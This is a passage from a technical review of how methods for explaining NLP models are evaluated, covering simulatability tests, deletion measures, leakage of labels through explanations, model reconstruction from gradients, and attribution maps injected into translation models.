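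DeepLIFT accounts for much of the difference between the students' rankings. With multitask learning, its average rank is 2.0 out of ten for BERT-large and 9.5 for BERT-base. At 4,000 reviews, the same DeepLIFT maps raised BERT-large's accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered BERT-base's by 1.6.

The top of the ranking is much steadier than the rest. Attention is among the best three methods for all seven combinations, and integrated gradients never falls below joint third. The ranking is therefore of some use for choosing between attention and gradient × input, but the order of LIME and DeepLIFT depends on the student.

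The number of marked words affects the ranking less. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT-base students on 2,000 reviews with the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the words marked, and attention scored highest every time. Its lead over integrated gradients was smallest at 5%, where it was 0.6 points with both attention regularisation and multitask learning. At the other sizes, the lead was between 1.5 and 1.7 points with attention regularisation, while with multitask learning it grew steadily to 2.8. At 40%, integrated gradients scored 92.1%, below both gradient norm and the student trained without maps, which scored 92.6%.

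### Why deletion tests prefer LIME

A more common way to compare methods is to delete words and measure how the teacher's output changes. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets for testing explanations, defines two such measures. Sufficiency is how much the probability of the model's predicted category falls when only the marked words remain, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when the marked words are deleted, so a high value is good. For example, a teacher might give a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, 0.90 with only the marked words and 0.60 without them. Sufficiency would then be 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.35.

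Pruthi and colleagues computed both for their teacher.

| Maps | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Student's average gain over random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Attention | 0.11 | 0.28 | 2.1 |
| Layer conductance | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.4 |
| Gradient norm | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
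| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Random | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0 |

LIME comes first on both deletion measures but is far behind the leaders when methods are judged by what students learn. The columns rank the remaining methods similarly, with attention, layer conductance and integrated gradients ahead of the other three. DeYoung and colleagues had already found LIME first on film reviews with a different model, though its lead over attention on sufficiency was tiny (0.093 against 0.097).

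The likely reason, given by Pruthi and colleagues, is that LIME itself works by deletion, so the deletion measures test it on the kind of input it was fitted to. The objection to attention maps is similar, but for LIME no experiment has separated the method's merits from its fit to the test.

Deleting words can also lower the output only because the altered input is unlike the training data, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues described for altered images. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that the output on such inputs depends partly on accidents like the model's random initial weights. They found that some ways of removing words produce less unfamiliar inputs than others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler version of both measures, which keeps every word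 but randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero, depending on the word's score. The student test avoids the problem because students and teacher see only whole reviews.

Even with perfect deletions, the two kinds of test would sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the teacher classifies a review as negative because of a misspelled word that appears nowhere else. A map that marks the misspelling correctly explains that output and would score well on deletion, but it would teach a student nothing that applies to other reviews. LIME fits a new linear model to each review, so its maps could each be accurate and still show little about how the teacher classifies reviews in general. Nobody has tested whether this explains LIME's low scores with students.

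The deletion measures don't always agree with each other either. As an invented example, suppose a model gives the review "great, not boring" a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.90 to "great" alone, 0.80 to "not boring", 0.60 to "great boring" and 0.50 to "not". A map that marks "great" has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.10. A map that marks "not" has a sufficiency of 0.40 and a comprehensiveness of 0.30. The first map is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

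Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity measures how well a map's scores predict the effect of small changes to the input. They argue that requiring a map to be faithful doesn't settle which input changes to try, which responses count in the map's favour or how to combine them, and that the map's intended use has to justify those choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites experiments by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that came first on one faithfulness measure often came last on another, and recommends reporting several measures. For images, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that three such measures each poorly predicted how useful the maps were in practice.

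The average tau between the students' rankings and those of the two deletion measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, is 0.39, not far below the average of 0.52 between one student and another. But it varies widely from student to student. For BERT-large with attention regularisation, tau is −0.06 with sufficiency and 0.00 with comprehensiveness. For the BiLSTM without attention, tau with sufficiency is 0.76, higher than that student's tau with any other student.

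## Can a map raise the score without explaining anything?

If students receive maps at test time, a label-coding map gives them a perfect score. Suppose the map of a 200-word review marks words 1 to 20 when the teacher's output is "positive" and words 21 to 40 when it is "negative". A student can match the teacher on every review, including those the teacher gets wrong, just by checking whether the first word is marked. The code would work equally well for a teacher that classified reviews at random, so the student learns nothing about how the teacher classifies.

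Label-coding maps do no better than random maps on deletion tests. Pruthi and colleagues measured a sufficiency of 0.29 and a comprehensiveness of 0.04 for both.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call explanations of this kind "Trojan". They studied models in which a selector picks some of the words in a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful explanation in one sense, because the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector can work out the answer itself and encode it in the pattern of its selections, so that the words no longer matter. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that requiring faithfulness does not rule out useless explanations. They also looked for such signals in trained models, and in every model the signals made the decisions at least somewhat easier to predict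 than a baseline did.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector can encode the category with a single mark per text, provided each text has one definite category and at least as many words as there are categories. The selector can mark the first word for one category, the second word for another, and so on. If training penalises every extra mark, which is a common way to keep explanations short, this code is the best solution.

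Integrated gradients, LIME and the other methods compared so far are not trained to communicate with a student, so they are unlikely to develop a code. Their maps can still reveal the teacher's output through the meaning of the marked words. If a review praises the acting but complains about the plot, and the teacher's output is "positive", many methods will mostly mark the praise. A student that sees a mark on "superb" can guess "positive" without knowing anything about the teacher.

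*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations that work entirely in this way. The experimenters chose words by how strongly they are associated with the model's output, and used nothing else from the model. On film reviews, ten such words scored 83.7% on EVAL-X and passed it, although EVAL-X is meant to expose coded explanations. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of the problem, in which an explanation is "encoding" if it predicts the output better than the values it shows would allow. For example, the opening words of a review reveal little about its sentiment, but in the position code the choice to mark them is enough to identify it.

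### The communication game

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat explanation as communication between an explainer and a layperson. A classifier C gives an output for a text x. The explainer E sees both and sends a message, which consists of a few words from the text. The layperson L, usually a simple model, sees only the message and has to recover the output. The communication success rate is the share of texts on which it succeeds:

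CSR = (1/N) Σ 1{L(E(xₙ, C(xₙ))) = C(xₙ)}

When the explainer sent ten words from an IMDb review, the layperson recovered the classifier's output 67.3% of the time when the words were random, 86.3% when they had the highest gradient × input scores, and 93.1% when they had the most attention. The rate rises at first as messages get longer, then falls. A message containing the whole review would convey nothing about the classifier, because the explainer would not have selected anything.

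Two features of the game make codes harder to use. The message is an unordered collection of words, so the position of a word in the text cannot carry information. The layperson is a linear model because, as Treviso and Martins point out, a more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.

Pruthi and colleagues object that label-coding maps would still get a perfect score. This is doubtful for the position code, since the layperson would receive a jumble of words from near the start of the review and could not easily tell whether they came from the first tenth or the next. Their other example does work, because the explainer could send a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative", and a linear model would learn this at once.

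The risk is greatest when the explainer and the layperson train together to maximise their success, which Treviso and Martins also tried. As precautions, they banned stopwords (very common words such as "the") from the messages and, by the end of training, gave the explainer the classifier's output only 20% of the time. They also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal representation of the text, to tie its messages to how the classifier works.

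They then tested the messages on 200 texts from each of two datasets, using both the linear model and people as laypersons. In SNLI, the second dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The layperson sees all of the second sentence but only the selected words from the first. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Explainer | IMDb, linear model | IMDb, people | SNLI, linear model | SNLI, people |
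|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the most attention | 93.0 | 89.25 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Explainer trained with the layperson | 98.5 | 96.75 | 93.5 | 58.0 |

On SNLI, joint training raised the linear model's success by 17 points and lowered people's by 14. This would be expected if the explainer and the linear model had developed a private code despite the precautions, although Treviso and Martins conclude only that the task needs more sophisticated explainers. On IMDb, people understood the messages very well, even though the messages averaged fewer than three words. But a message containing a typical word of praise can be easy to understand whether or not the classifier relied on that word.

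### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, accept that explanations will leak the model's answer and try to correct the score for it. They worked with written explanations. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the choices are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" gives away the model's answer but is still sensible. They estimate that about 85% of the explanations people wrote for questions like this one leak the answer, and about 97% of those for SNLI do. They therefore don't regard leakage as a fault in itself and want to measure what an explanation contributes besides the answer.

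Their student, which they call a simulator, is the language model T5. It predicts the teacher's output from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. One simulator can do all three because the experimenters randomly hide either the input or the explanation during training. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone. The score, known as LAS, is

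LAS = ½ (G₀ + G₁)

Gₖ = (1/nₖ) Σ (1{ŷᵢ | xᵢ, eᵢ} − 1{ŷᵢ | xᵢ})

Here G₁ is the average gain over the n₁ inputs with leaking explanations, and G₀ is the average gain over the other n₀ inputs. The first term in the sum is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the teacher's output ŷᵢ from the input xᵢ and the explanation eᵢ. The second is 1 if it does so from xᵢ alone.

Here is an invented example with 100 inputs.

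| Explanations | Inputs | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | 30 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 13 (65%) | 5 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 93 | 25 |

The plain gain is 25 points, but LAS is (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5 because it gives the 20 inputs without leakage the same total weight as the other 80.

The correction can reverse which explanations score higher. On the multiple-choice questions, the simulator was right 92.3% of the time with explanations that a model wrote after choosing its answer, and 90.1% of the time with human explanations. But LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones. On SNLI, explanations from the same kind of model gave a simulation accuracy of 99.97% but a LAS of only 4.3.

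Pruthi and colleagues object that it is unclear how averaging the two groups solves the problem. The leaking group still has half the weight in the average, and in the invented example it contributes 15 of the 17.5 points. If every explanation leaks, n₀ is zero and LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, they argue, the score will be high even though the explanations are trivial, but it will actually depend almost entirely on that one case. With a gain of 30 points in the leaking group, LAS would be −35, 15 or 65, depending on whether the remaining explanation made the simulator's prediction worse, left it unchanged or made it better.

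In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran into both problems when they scored explanations that merely stated the correct answer, such as "The answer is True." On yes-or-no questions, LAS was undefined because every explanation leaked the answer. On multiple-choice questions, these explanations scored 0.506, compared with 0.365 for explanations written by people.

Another objection is that LAS treats leakage as all or nothing. Hase and colleagues had already tested this by dividing explanations into as many as 100 levels of leakage, and the scores typically changed by less than 1 point. That test does not address the problem of a group that is empty or nearly empty. If 97% of explanations leak, each nonleaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. The simulator also misses many leaks. Three of the researchers made the same predictions themselves for 600 cases, chosen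 to balance the groups. They judged that 87 of the 214 explanations the simulator had classed as nonleaking did leak.

Jiang and colleagues try to remove the leak before scoring. They train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and use integrated gradients to find the words it relies on. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and a penalty during training pushes the student to ignore whatever differs between the versions. The score is the average increase in the log-probability of the correct answer. On the yes-or-no questions, the answer alone scored 0.038 with the steps against leakage and 0.673 without them. Human explanations scored 0.115 with these steps and 0.121 without them. Adding the answer to the explanations, with the steps in place, gave a score of 0.119. The method depends on rewriting sentences, so it doesn't carry over directly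 to maps, where the leak may lie in the choice of words to mark.

### Keeping explanations out of the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid these corrections by withholding maps at test time. A map that encodes the label is then useless to the student, so the student can be as powerful as the experimenters like.

A compromise is to show the student an explanation of one output and ask it to predict another. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question, for example about a patient's risk of heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model uses the explanation to predict the first model's answer to the same question with some details changed. Hong and Roth also use this kind of test. An explanation that only restates the original answer no longer guarantees a correct prediction, but it can still help. If the answer stays the same for 80% of the changed questions,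 a student that always repeats the original answer scores 80%. A fair control student therefore needs to know the original answer too.

Explanations can leak information even when the student never sees one at test time. *ConSim* (2025) gives a large language model examples of a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and asks it to predict the outputs for new texts, which come without explanations to prevent leakage. The explanations list concepts the classifier appears to use. In a task of identifying people's occupations from short biographies, a concept for "dentist" might be "Dentistry, teeth".

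Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated these experiments and found two shortcuts. One is that the language model can do the task itself. They balanced the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language model scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. It must therefore have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without learning anything about the classifier. Adding explanations changed its predictions little.

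*ConSim* tries to block this shortcut by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so the language model must infer each label's meaning from the examples. Poché and colleagues showed that this opens another shortcut. They added a baseline whose "explanation" is just the name of the predicted category, which links "Class_0" to "surgeon". This baseline beat every real concept method they tested. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might behave differently. They recommend including a baseline that leaks the category names in every such test and using more examples that the classifier gets wrong.

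A student trained on thousands of the teacher's outputs soon learns what each label stands for, so the leak through anonymous labels is mostly a danger when the student sees only a few examples. But maps can also help a trained student by teaching it the task. Suppose a method marks, for each positive output, the words most typical of positive reviews in some larger collection, as in the *Goodhart's Law* experiment. A student with only 500 reviews would probably learn from these maps which words express praise, and its simulation accuracy would rise, even though the maps would not show which words the teacher relied on. The random and label-coding controls would not reveal this. A control with maps made from word counts could, but Pruthi and colleagues did not include one.

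### Maps that reveal the teacher's weights

A map can also raise the score by giving the student a full description of the teacher. Suppose a teacher classifies reviews by adding 2 for each "enjoyable", subtracting 3 for each "boring", and so on for every word in its vocabulary. The gradient of its output with respect to these word counts is the list of weights (2, −3 and so on), which is the same for every review. A student that copies one complete gradient map will match the teacher on every input.

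Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied this as a problem for companies that want to explain their models' decisions but keep the models secret. They extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each unit contributes to the output only where Aᵢ · x is positive. Between the boundaries where units switch on or off, the network is linear, so its gradient is constant. Crossing one boundary changes the gradient by that unit's weights. For example, if f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − 3 max(x₂, 0), the gradient is (2, 0) at (1, −0.1) and (2, −3) at (1, 0.1). The difference, (0, −3), gives the weights of the second unit.

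The method of Milli and colleagues uses binary search along a random line to find these changes. This recovers each unit's weights up to their sign, and solving 2h linear equations then determines the signs. If the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, the number of gradients needed grows like h log h, regardless of the input dimension. With outputs alone, the number of outputs needed grows at least in proportion to h times the input dimension.

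They also trained ordinary students to match either the teacher's outputs alone or both its outputs and gradients. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 contains small photographs in ten categories. A convolutional network is a standard type of image classifier.

| Teacher | Images needed with outputs alone | Images needed with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 784 | 1 |
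| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1,000 | 10 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR10 | 10,000 | 100 |

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the one-layer network has 784 weights to find for each output. For two larger CIFAR10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients cut the number of images needed to reach 75% accuracy about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which makes a cleaner map by averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, made practically no difference to this reduction.

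Gradients helped the student even when the images were random noise. With ten noise images and the teacher's gradients for them, a student classified 84% of real digits correctly. With 10,000 noise images and the teacher's outputs alone, it reached 71%. A person looking at a gradient map of random noise would learn almost nothing about how the network recognises digits. In such a case, the student's high score shows that it has learned to do what the teacher does, but it is a poor guide to whether the map would help a person.

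This is why Pruthi and colleagues limit the format of the maps. Keeping only the top 10% of the scores removes their signs and sizes. A complete gradient map of an MNIST image contains 784 numbers, or about 25,000 bits at the usual precision, while a choice of 78 pixels out of 784 conveys at most about 360 bits. For film reviews, 2,000 maps that each mark 20 words out of 200 can convey about 180,000 bits. The roughly 110 million weights of the BERT-base teacher take up about 20,000 times as many bits, so the maps could not contain even an encoded copy of them.

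The cut still lets a student learn about the weights gradually, as it should. If the teacher is linear and the maps mark the words with the largest weights, each map shows that the marked words matter more than the unmarked ones. Over many reviews, a student, or a person shown the same marks, can work out which words matter most and use the teacher's outputs to infer whether they count for or against a film.

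Giving the student a different architecture from the teacher's is a weaker safeguard. In Milli and colleagues' experiments, gradients still let a two-layer student reconstruct a one-layer teacher from about 100 times fewer images. Gradients reduced the number about tenfold when a VGG11 student learned from a ResNet-18 teacher, but helped very little when the roles were reversed.

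## What happened when maps were injected into a translation model?

The translation experiments of Nourbakhsh and colleagues lack both safeguards that Pruthi and colleagues used, because the student receives a complete map for every sentence, even at test time. The student's gains are several times larger than those on film reviews, but some of the improvement may come from information in the maps about the translation it is supposed to produce.

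### How a map enters the student's attention

The experiments use two kinds of teacher. Each Marian-MT model translates from one language into another and has about 74 million parameters, while mBART handles many languages and has 610 million. The student has the same architecture as Marian-MT but starts from random weights. It trains on 220,000 sentence pairs for each of the three source languages.

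These models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, using attention to mix information between source words. The decoder then writes the English sentence one word at a time, using cross-attention to draw on the source words.

Each map is a grid with a row per source word and a column per English word of the finished translation. (The models actually work with tokens, which may be pieces of words.)

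Six of the eight methods appeared in the classification experiments or their background: gradient norm, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, attention and value zeroing. Of the other two, GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between a slightly altered input and randomly chosen baselines. Layer gradient × activation applies the gradient × input formula to the encoder's last layer instead of the original word vectors.

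The gradient-based methods first produce a vector for each pair of words, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues use its length as the score. This removes the signs, so the scores from integrated gradients no longer add up to the change in the output. They then rescale each column to run from 0 to 1:

e′ᵢⱼ = (eᵢⱼ − minⱼ) / (maxⱼ − minⱼ)

Here eᵢⱼ is the score of source word i for English word j, and minⱼ and maxⱼ are the lowest and highest scores in column j. Scores of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 become 1, 0 and 0.4. Every column ends up with a 1 and a 0, even if the original scores were almost equal.

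To compute its own attention, the student gives each pair of words a raw score, then converts the scores into proportions with the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The experimenters change the raw scores before the softmax, using one of four operators. The table shows how each operator changes raw scores of (2, 1, 0) when the map is (0, 1, 0.5).

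| Operator | Raw scores after the change | Resulting attention |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Addition | 2, 2, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| Averaging | 1, 1, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.19 |
| Replacement | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 |

When raw scores are positive, multiplication acts as the gate that Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe, suppressing pairs with map scores near 0 and leaving pairs with scores near 1 largely unchanged. But multiplying a negative raw score by a map score near 0 raises it. If the third word had a raw score of −3, it would get 0.5% of the attention without a map. Multiplying by a map score of 0 would raise its raw score to 0 and its share to 21%, even though a map score of 0 marks the word as unimportant.

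However, the student trains with the map in place and can learn raw scores that suit the operator, which probably favours multiplication. Under addition, a map can change the ratio between two words' attention by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Averaging halves both the raw scores and the map. The student can make up for the first by learning to double its raw scores, but the limit on the map's effect still falls to about 1.6. Under replacement, no word can get more than 2.7 times as much attention as another. Multiplication has no such limit, because the student can learn larger raw scores. For example, two raw scores of 10, multiplied by 1 and 0.5, become 10 and 5, so one word gets about 150 times as much attention as the other.

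### The gains in translation quality

The main measure is BLEU, which counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference translation. For the German sentence "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre", the human reference is "I thought that would be the end of it." A student with value zeroing maps wrote "I thought this might be the end of it." If the full stop counts as a word, the reference contains 8 of the student's 10 words, 6 of its 9 two-word sequences, 4 of its 8 three-word sequences and 3 of its 7 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four shares is 0.58, so the translation scores 58 out of 100. BLEU also penalises translations that are shorter than the reference.

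The student without maps produced "I thought it was finished." This is a reasonable translation, but it scores only 10 because BLEU measures how closely the wording matches the reference.

The next table gives the BLEU scores for human references when the experimenters multiplied the encoder's attention by the maps.

| Maps | German, Marian-MT | French, Marian-MT | Arabic, Marian-MT | German, mBART | French, mBART | Arabic, mBART |
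|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 | 63.0 | 74.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 53.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Gradient norm | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 | 38.0 | 54.5 |
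| Gradient × input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 | 32.7 | 48.3 |

The same three methods lead in every column, and GradientSHAP is always last. The other four score within 2.5 points of each other in each column. The paper reports one score per setting and doesn't estimate how much scores vary between runs, so the order of those four methods means little.

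The choice of layer also affects the ranking. Layer gradient × activation uses the same formula as gradient × input, but applying it to the encoder's last layer adds between 3 and 6 points. The scores for attention and value zeroing are averaged over all layers, while those for the other gradient methods are taken at the input. Part of the top methods' lead could therefore come from the choice of layer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call for a more systematic study of layers.

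Multiplication was almost always the best operator and averaging the worst, as the limits on their influence would suggest.

| Operator | Attention, German, Marian-MT | Value zeroing, German, Marian-MT | Attention, French, mBART | Value zeroing, French, mBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 40.5 | 41.8 | 31.8 | 51.2 |
| Multiplication | 45.8 | 45.8 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Averaging | 37.3 | 40.2 | 30.8 | 45.2 |
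| Replacement | 40.2 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 48.9 |

The difference is largest for mBART's attention maps, which give the last source token a high score in every column. Most of the information is in the small scores of the other tokens. Adding these small scores hardly changes the student's attention, but with multiplication the student can amplify them by learning large raw scores. On German, adding these maps lowered the translation score from 26.1 to 25.0.

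The oddest result comes from replacement, which swaps the encoder's own attention for a nearly even spread. In a 30-word sentence, no word can receive more than about 9% of the attention. A student with this handicap still gained 14 points on German from Marian-MT's attention maps, so the maps must contain something very useful for producing the reference translation.

The student also doesn't need the map in all eight of its attention heads. Injecting German maps into only four heads raised the score from 45.8 to 47.2 with multiplied attention maps and lowered it slightly, from 45.8 to 44.8, with value zeroing.

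### Why the maps hurt in cross-attention

Encoder attention is a strange place to put these maps because it connects source words with each other, whereas the maps connect source words with English words. After injection, a score for source word 3 and English word 5 may affect the attention between the third and fifth source words, which may be unrelated.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues injected Marian-MT's maps into the cross-attention, which seems the natural place because it connects the same words as the map. BLEU fell in 78 of 96 combinations of language, method and operator. The largest gain was 4.7 points, from integrated gradients on French. Replacing the cross-attention with attention maps lowered the German score from 25.8 to 15.7.

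They suspect that the map gets out of step with the student's translation. During training, the decoder receives the correct previous words, so the map's column at each step matches the word it has to write next. At test time, the student continues from its own words. If it has used one word more than the reference, every later column points it to the source of the wrong word, and the map can prevent it from recovering. When the map is in the encoder, the student can use all of it before writing anything.

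Some of the cross-attention results are hard to attribute to the maps. With replacement on Arabic, six methods scored between 13.7 and 14.5, while gradient norm scored 40.0 and value zeroing 39.1. When Marian-MT's Arabic maps were injected into the encoder, gradient norm and gradient × input were never more than half a point apart. Their 26-point gap in cross-attention therefore probably reflects how the students trained more than how well the maps explain the teacher.

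### Reproducing the teacher's own translations

When the maps are computed from human reference translations, they show what the teacher would draw on if it had to produce those sentences, and the student's score measures how well it reproduces a person's wording. To measure how well the student simulates the teacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment with Marian-MT's own translations, using them to compute the maps, train the student and score its output. These are the BLEU scores with multiplication in the encoder.

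| Maps | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Gradient norm | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient × input | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

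Even without maps, the student came much closer to the teacher's translations than to human ones, probably because a model's word choices are more regular than those of many translators. The best maps still add 20 to 30 points, and the same three methods lead.

The middle of the French ranking again looks unreliable. Gradient norm beats gradient × input by 11 points, but when the target was the human reference, the two differed by no more than 0.3 points with any operator.

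### How much of the translation the maps give away

Nourbakhsh and colleagues call their design an "oracle setting" because the map depends on the translation that the student has to produce. They describe the maps as an auxiliary "memory" from which the student can reconstruct that translation. They therefore treat the scores as relative measures of explanation quality, not as ordinary translation results. This restriction is sensible, but comparing the methods is fair only if their maps all leak the same amount of information about the translation.

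The maps all leak the length of the translation, regardless of method, because each has one column per English token. The translations printed for "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" suggest that students use this information. The human reference has nine words, and the student without a map wrote five. With Marian-MT's maps of the reference, seven of the eight students wrote nine words and the other wrote eight. Marian-MT's own translation, "I thought it was over", has five words, and all eight students with maps of that translation wrote five.

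This is only one sentence, and length can't explain most of the gains. GradientSHAP's maps have the same number of columns as the others, but they raised the German score by only 3.3 points with Marian-MT as the teacher and lowered it by 1.2 points with mBART.

The larger leak is probably word alignment, meaning which source word each English word corresponds to. For example, a translator could translate "Gestern kam der Brief an" as "Yesterday the letter arrived" or "The letter arrived yesterday". If the map's first column points to "Gestern" (yesterday), the student learns that this particular translation starts with "Yesterday", but nothing about how the teacher translates.

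Methods differ in how clearly their maps show the alignment, so this leak does not cancel out when methods are compared. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that maps from the three leading methods have lower entropy, meaning each column's scores are concentrated on fewer source words. They also saw clearer diagonal lines in the better maps. A map that traces an alignment between languages with similar word order should have both features.

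Alignment may also be part of a correct explanation. A teacher that outputs "letter" probably relies on "Brief", so a faithful map should usually mark "Brief". But a procedure that worked out the alignment without using the teacher might score just as well.

A faithful map could even do worse. In "Ich kaufte eine Lampe, aber sie war kaputt" (I bought a lamp, but it was broken), "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "it". A teacher that correctly writes "it" may have relied heavily on "Lampe". A map that marked "Lampe" would accurately show what the teacher used but blur the alignment between "sie" and "it".

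### Which controls could separate leakage from explanation

The experimenters tried two kinds of artificial map, one filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 and the other nearly diagonal, as if both sentences had the same word order.

| Maps | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Random | 23.0 | 24.9 | 38.0 |
| Nearly diagonal | 21.6 | 24.1 | 37.3 |

Both kinds of artificial map lowered the scores, so the gains from real maps can't be a generic effect of injecting something into attention, such as the regularisation that may have helped one of the film-review students. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that useful maps must contain some meaningful alignment. But the artificial maps lack both the alignment of the particular translation and any information about the teacher, so their failure can't show which of the two the student needs.

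A better control would be a map that contains word alignments but no information from the teacher. Programs such as fast-align find word alignments from the statistics of many sentence pairs, without a neural translation model. The experimenters could convert fast-align's output for each test sentence and its translation into a grid of zeros and ones and inject it like any other map. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared fast-align's alignments with the attention of translation models and found that they may not match, so the two kinds of map could affect the student differently. If the student gained as much from fast-align's maps as from attention maps, the experiment would give no reason to think the attention maps had taught it anything about the teacher.

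Another control would use maps from an untrained teacher, a network with Marian-MT's architecture but random weights. Running the same attribution methods on this network with the same sentence pairs would produce maps that have the right length and might reflect which words appear in the translation, but could not reflect anything the real teacher learned in training. Subtracting this control's gain for each method would remove leaks that come from the method and architecture alone. It would not remove the alignment information in a trained teacher's maps, so the two controls complement each other.

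Three of the researchers had come close to such a comparison in a 2025 study. As Nourbakhsh and colleagues recount, it injected maps as hard alignments, in which a source word is either linked to an English word or not, and compared them with linguistic information such as parts of speech and grammatical dependencies within a sentence. This information is independent of the teacher, but it can't replace an alignment control because it doesn't show which source word matches which English word.

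Withholding the maps at test time would remove the leak. This is difficult with injection, because a student trained with a map in its attention would then have to work without one. Attention regularisation avoids this problem because the map affects only the loss.

### An earlier test with selected words

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a design that reveals much less of the translation. The teacher predicts each English word from the source sentence and the English words so far. An attribution method scores all of these words by how much they mattered to the prediction. The experimenters keep the k highest-scoring source words and the k highest-scoring English words, and train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the teacher's next word from these alone.

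For example, the teacher might be translating "Der Hund schläft" and have written only "The" so far. With k = 1, a good method would probably select "Hund" and "The", and the surrogate should predict "dog" from them. The surrogate gets no information about later English words.

Ideally, the score would come from the best possible surrogate, because a poor surrogate could make good selections look bad. Li and colleagues approximate this with three network architectures. They measure perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the surrogate gives the teacher's word. A perplexity of 5 means the surrogate is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among five words, so lower is better.

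The experiment compared attention, gradient norm, gradient × input and prediction difference. Prediction difference sets a word's vector to zero and measures how far the probability of the teacher's next word falls. The table gives perplexities for transformer teachers on three large translation datasets, calculated using a surrogate with attention.

| Method | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
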